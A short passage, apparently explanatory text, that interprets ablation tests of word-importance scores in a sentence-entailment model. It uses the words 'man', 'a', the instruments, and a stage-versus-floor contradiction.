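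"Man" and "a" need separate tests, because the instruments alone could explain the result of the random-word control. Deleting "man" from the hypothesis shifts probability from contradiction to neutral. If replacing "man" with "woman" in both texts leaves the probability at 0.91, the prediction depends on the two people matching, not on the word "man" itself. If deleting "a" lowers the probability only to 0.91, and replacing it with "one" changes nothing, its high importance score is probably wrong.

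Given these results, the colour on "guitar", "banjo" and "man" reflects a relation between the texts, while the colour on "a" is an error of the scoring method. The method also missed the conflict between "stage" and "floor", which is enough to make the texts contradict each other even without the instruments.
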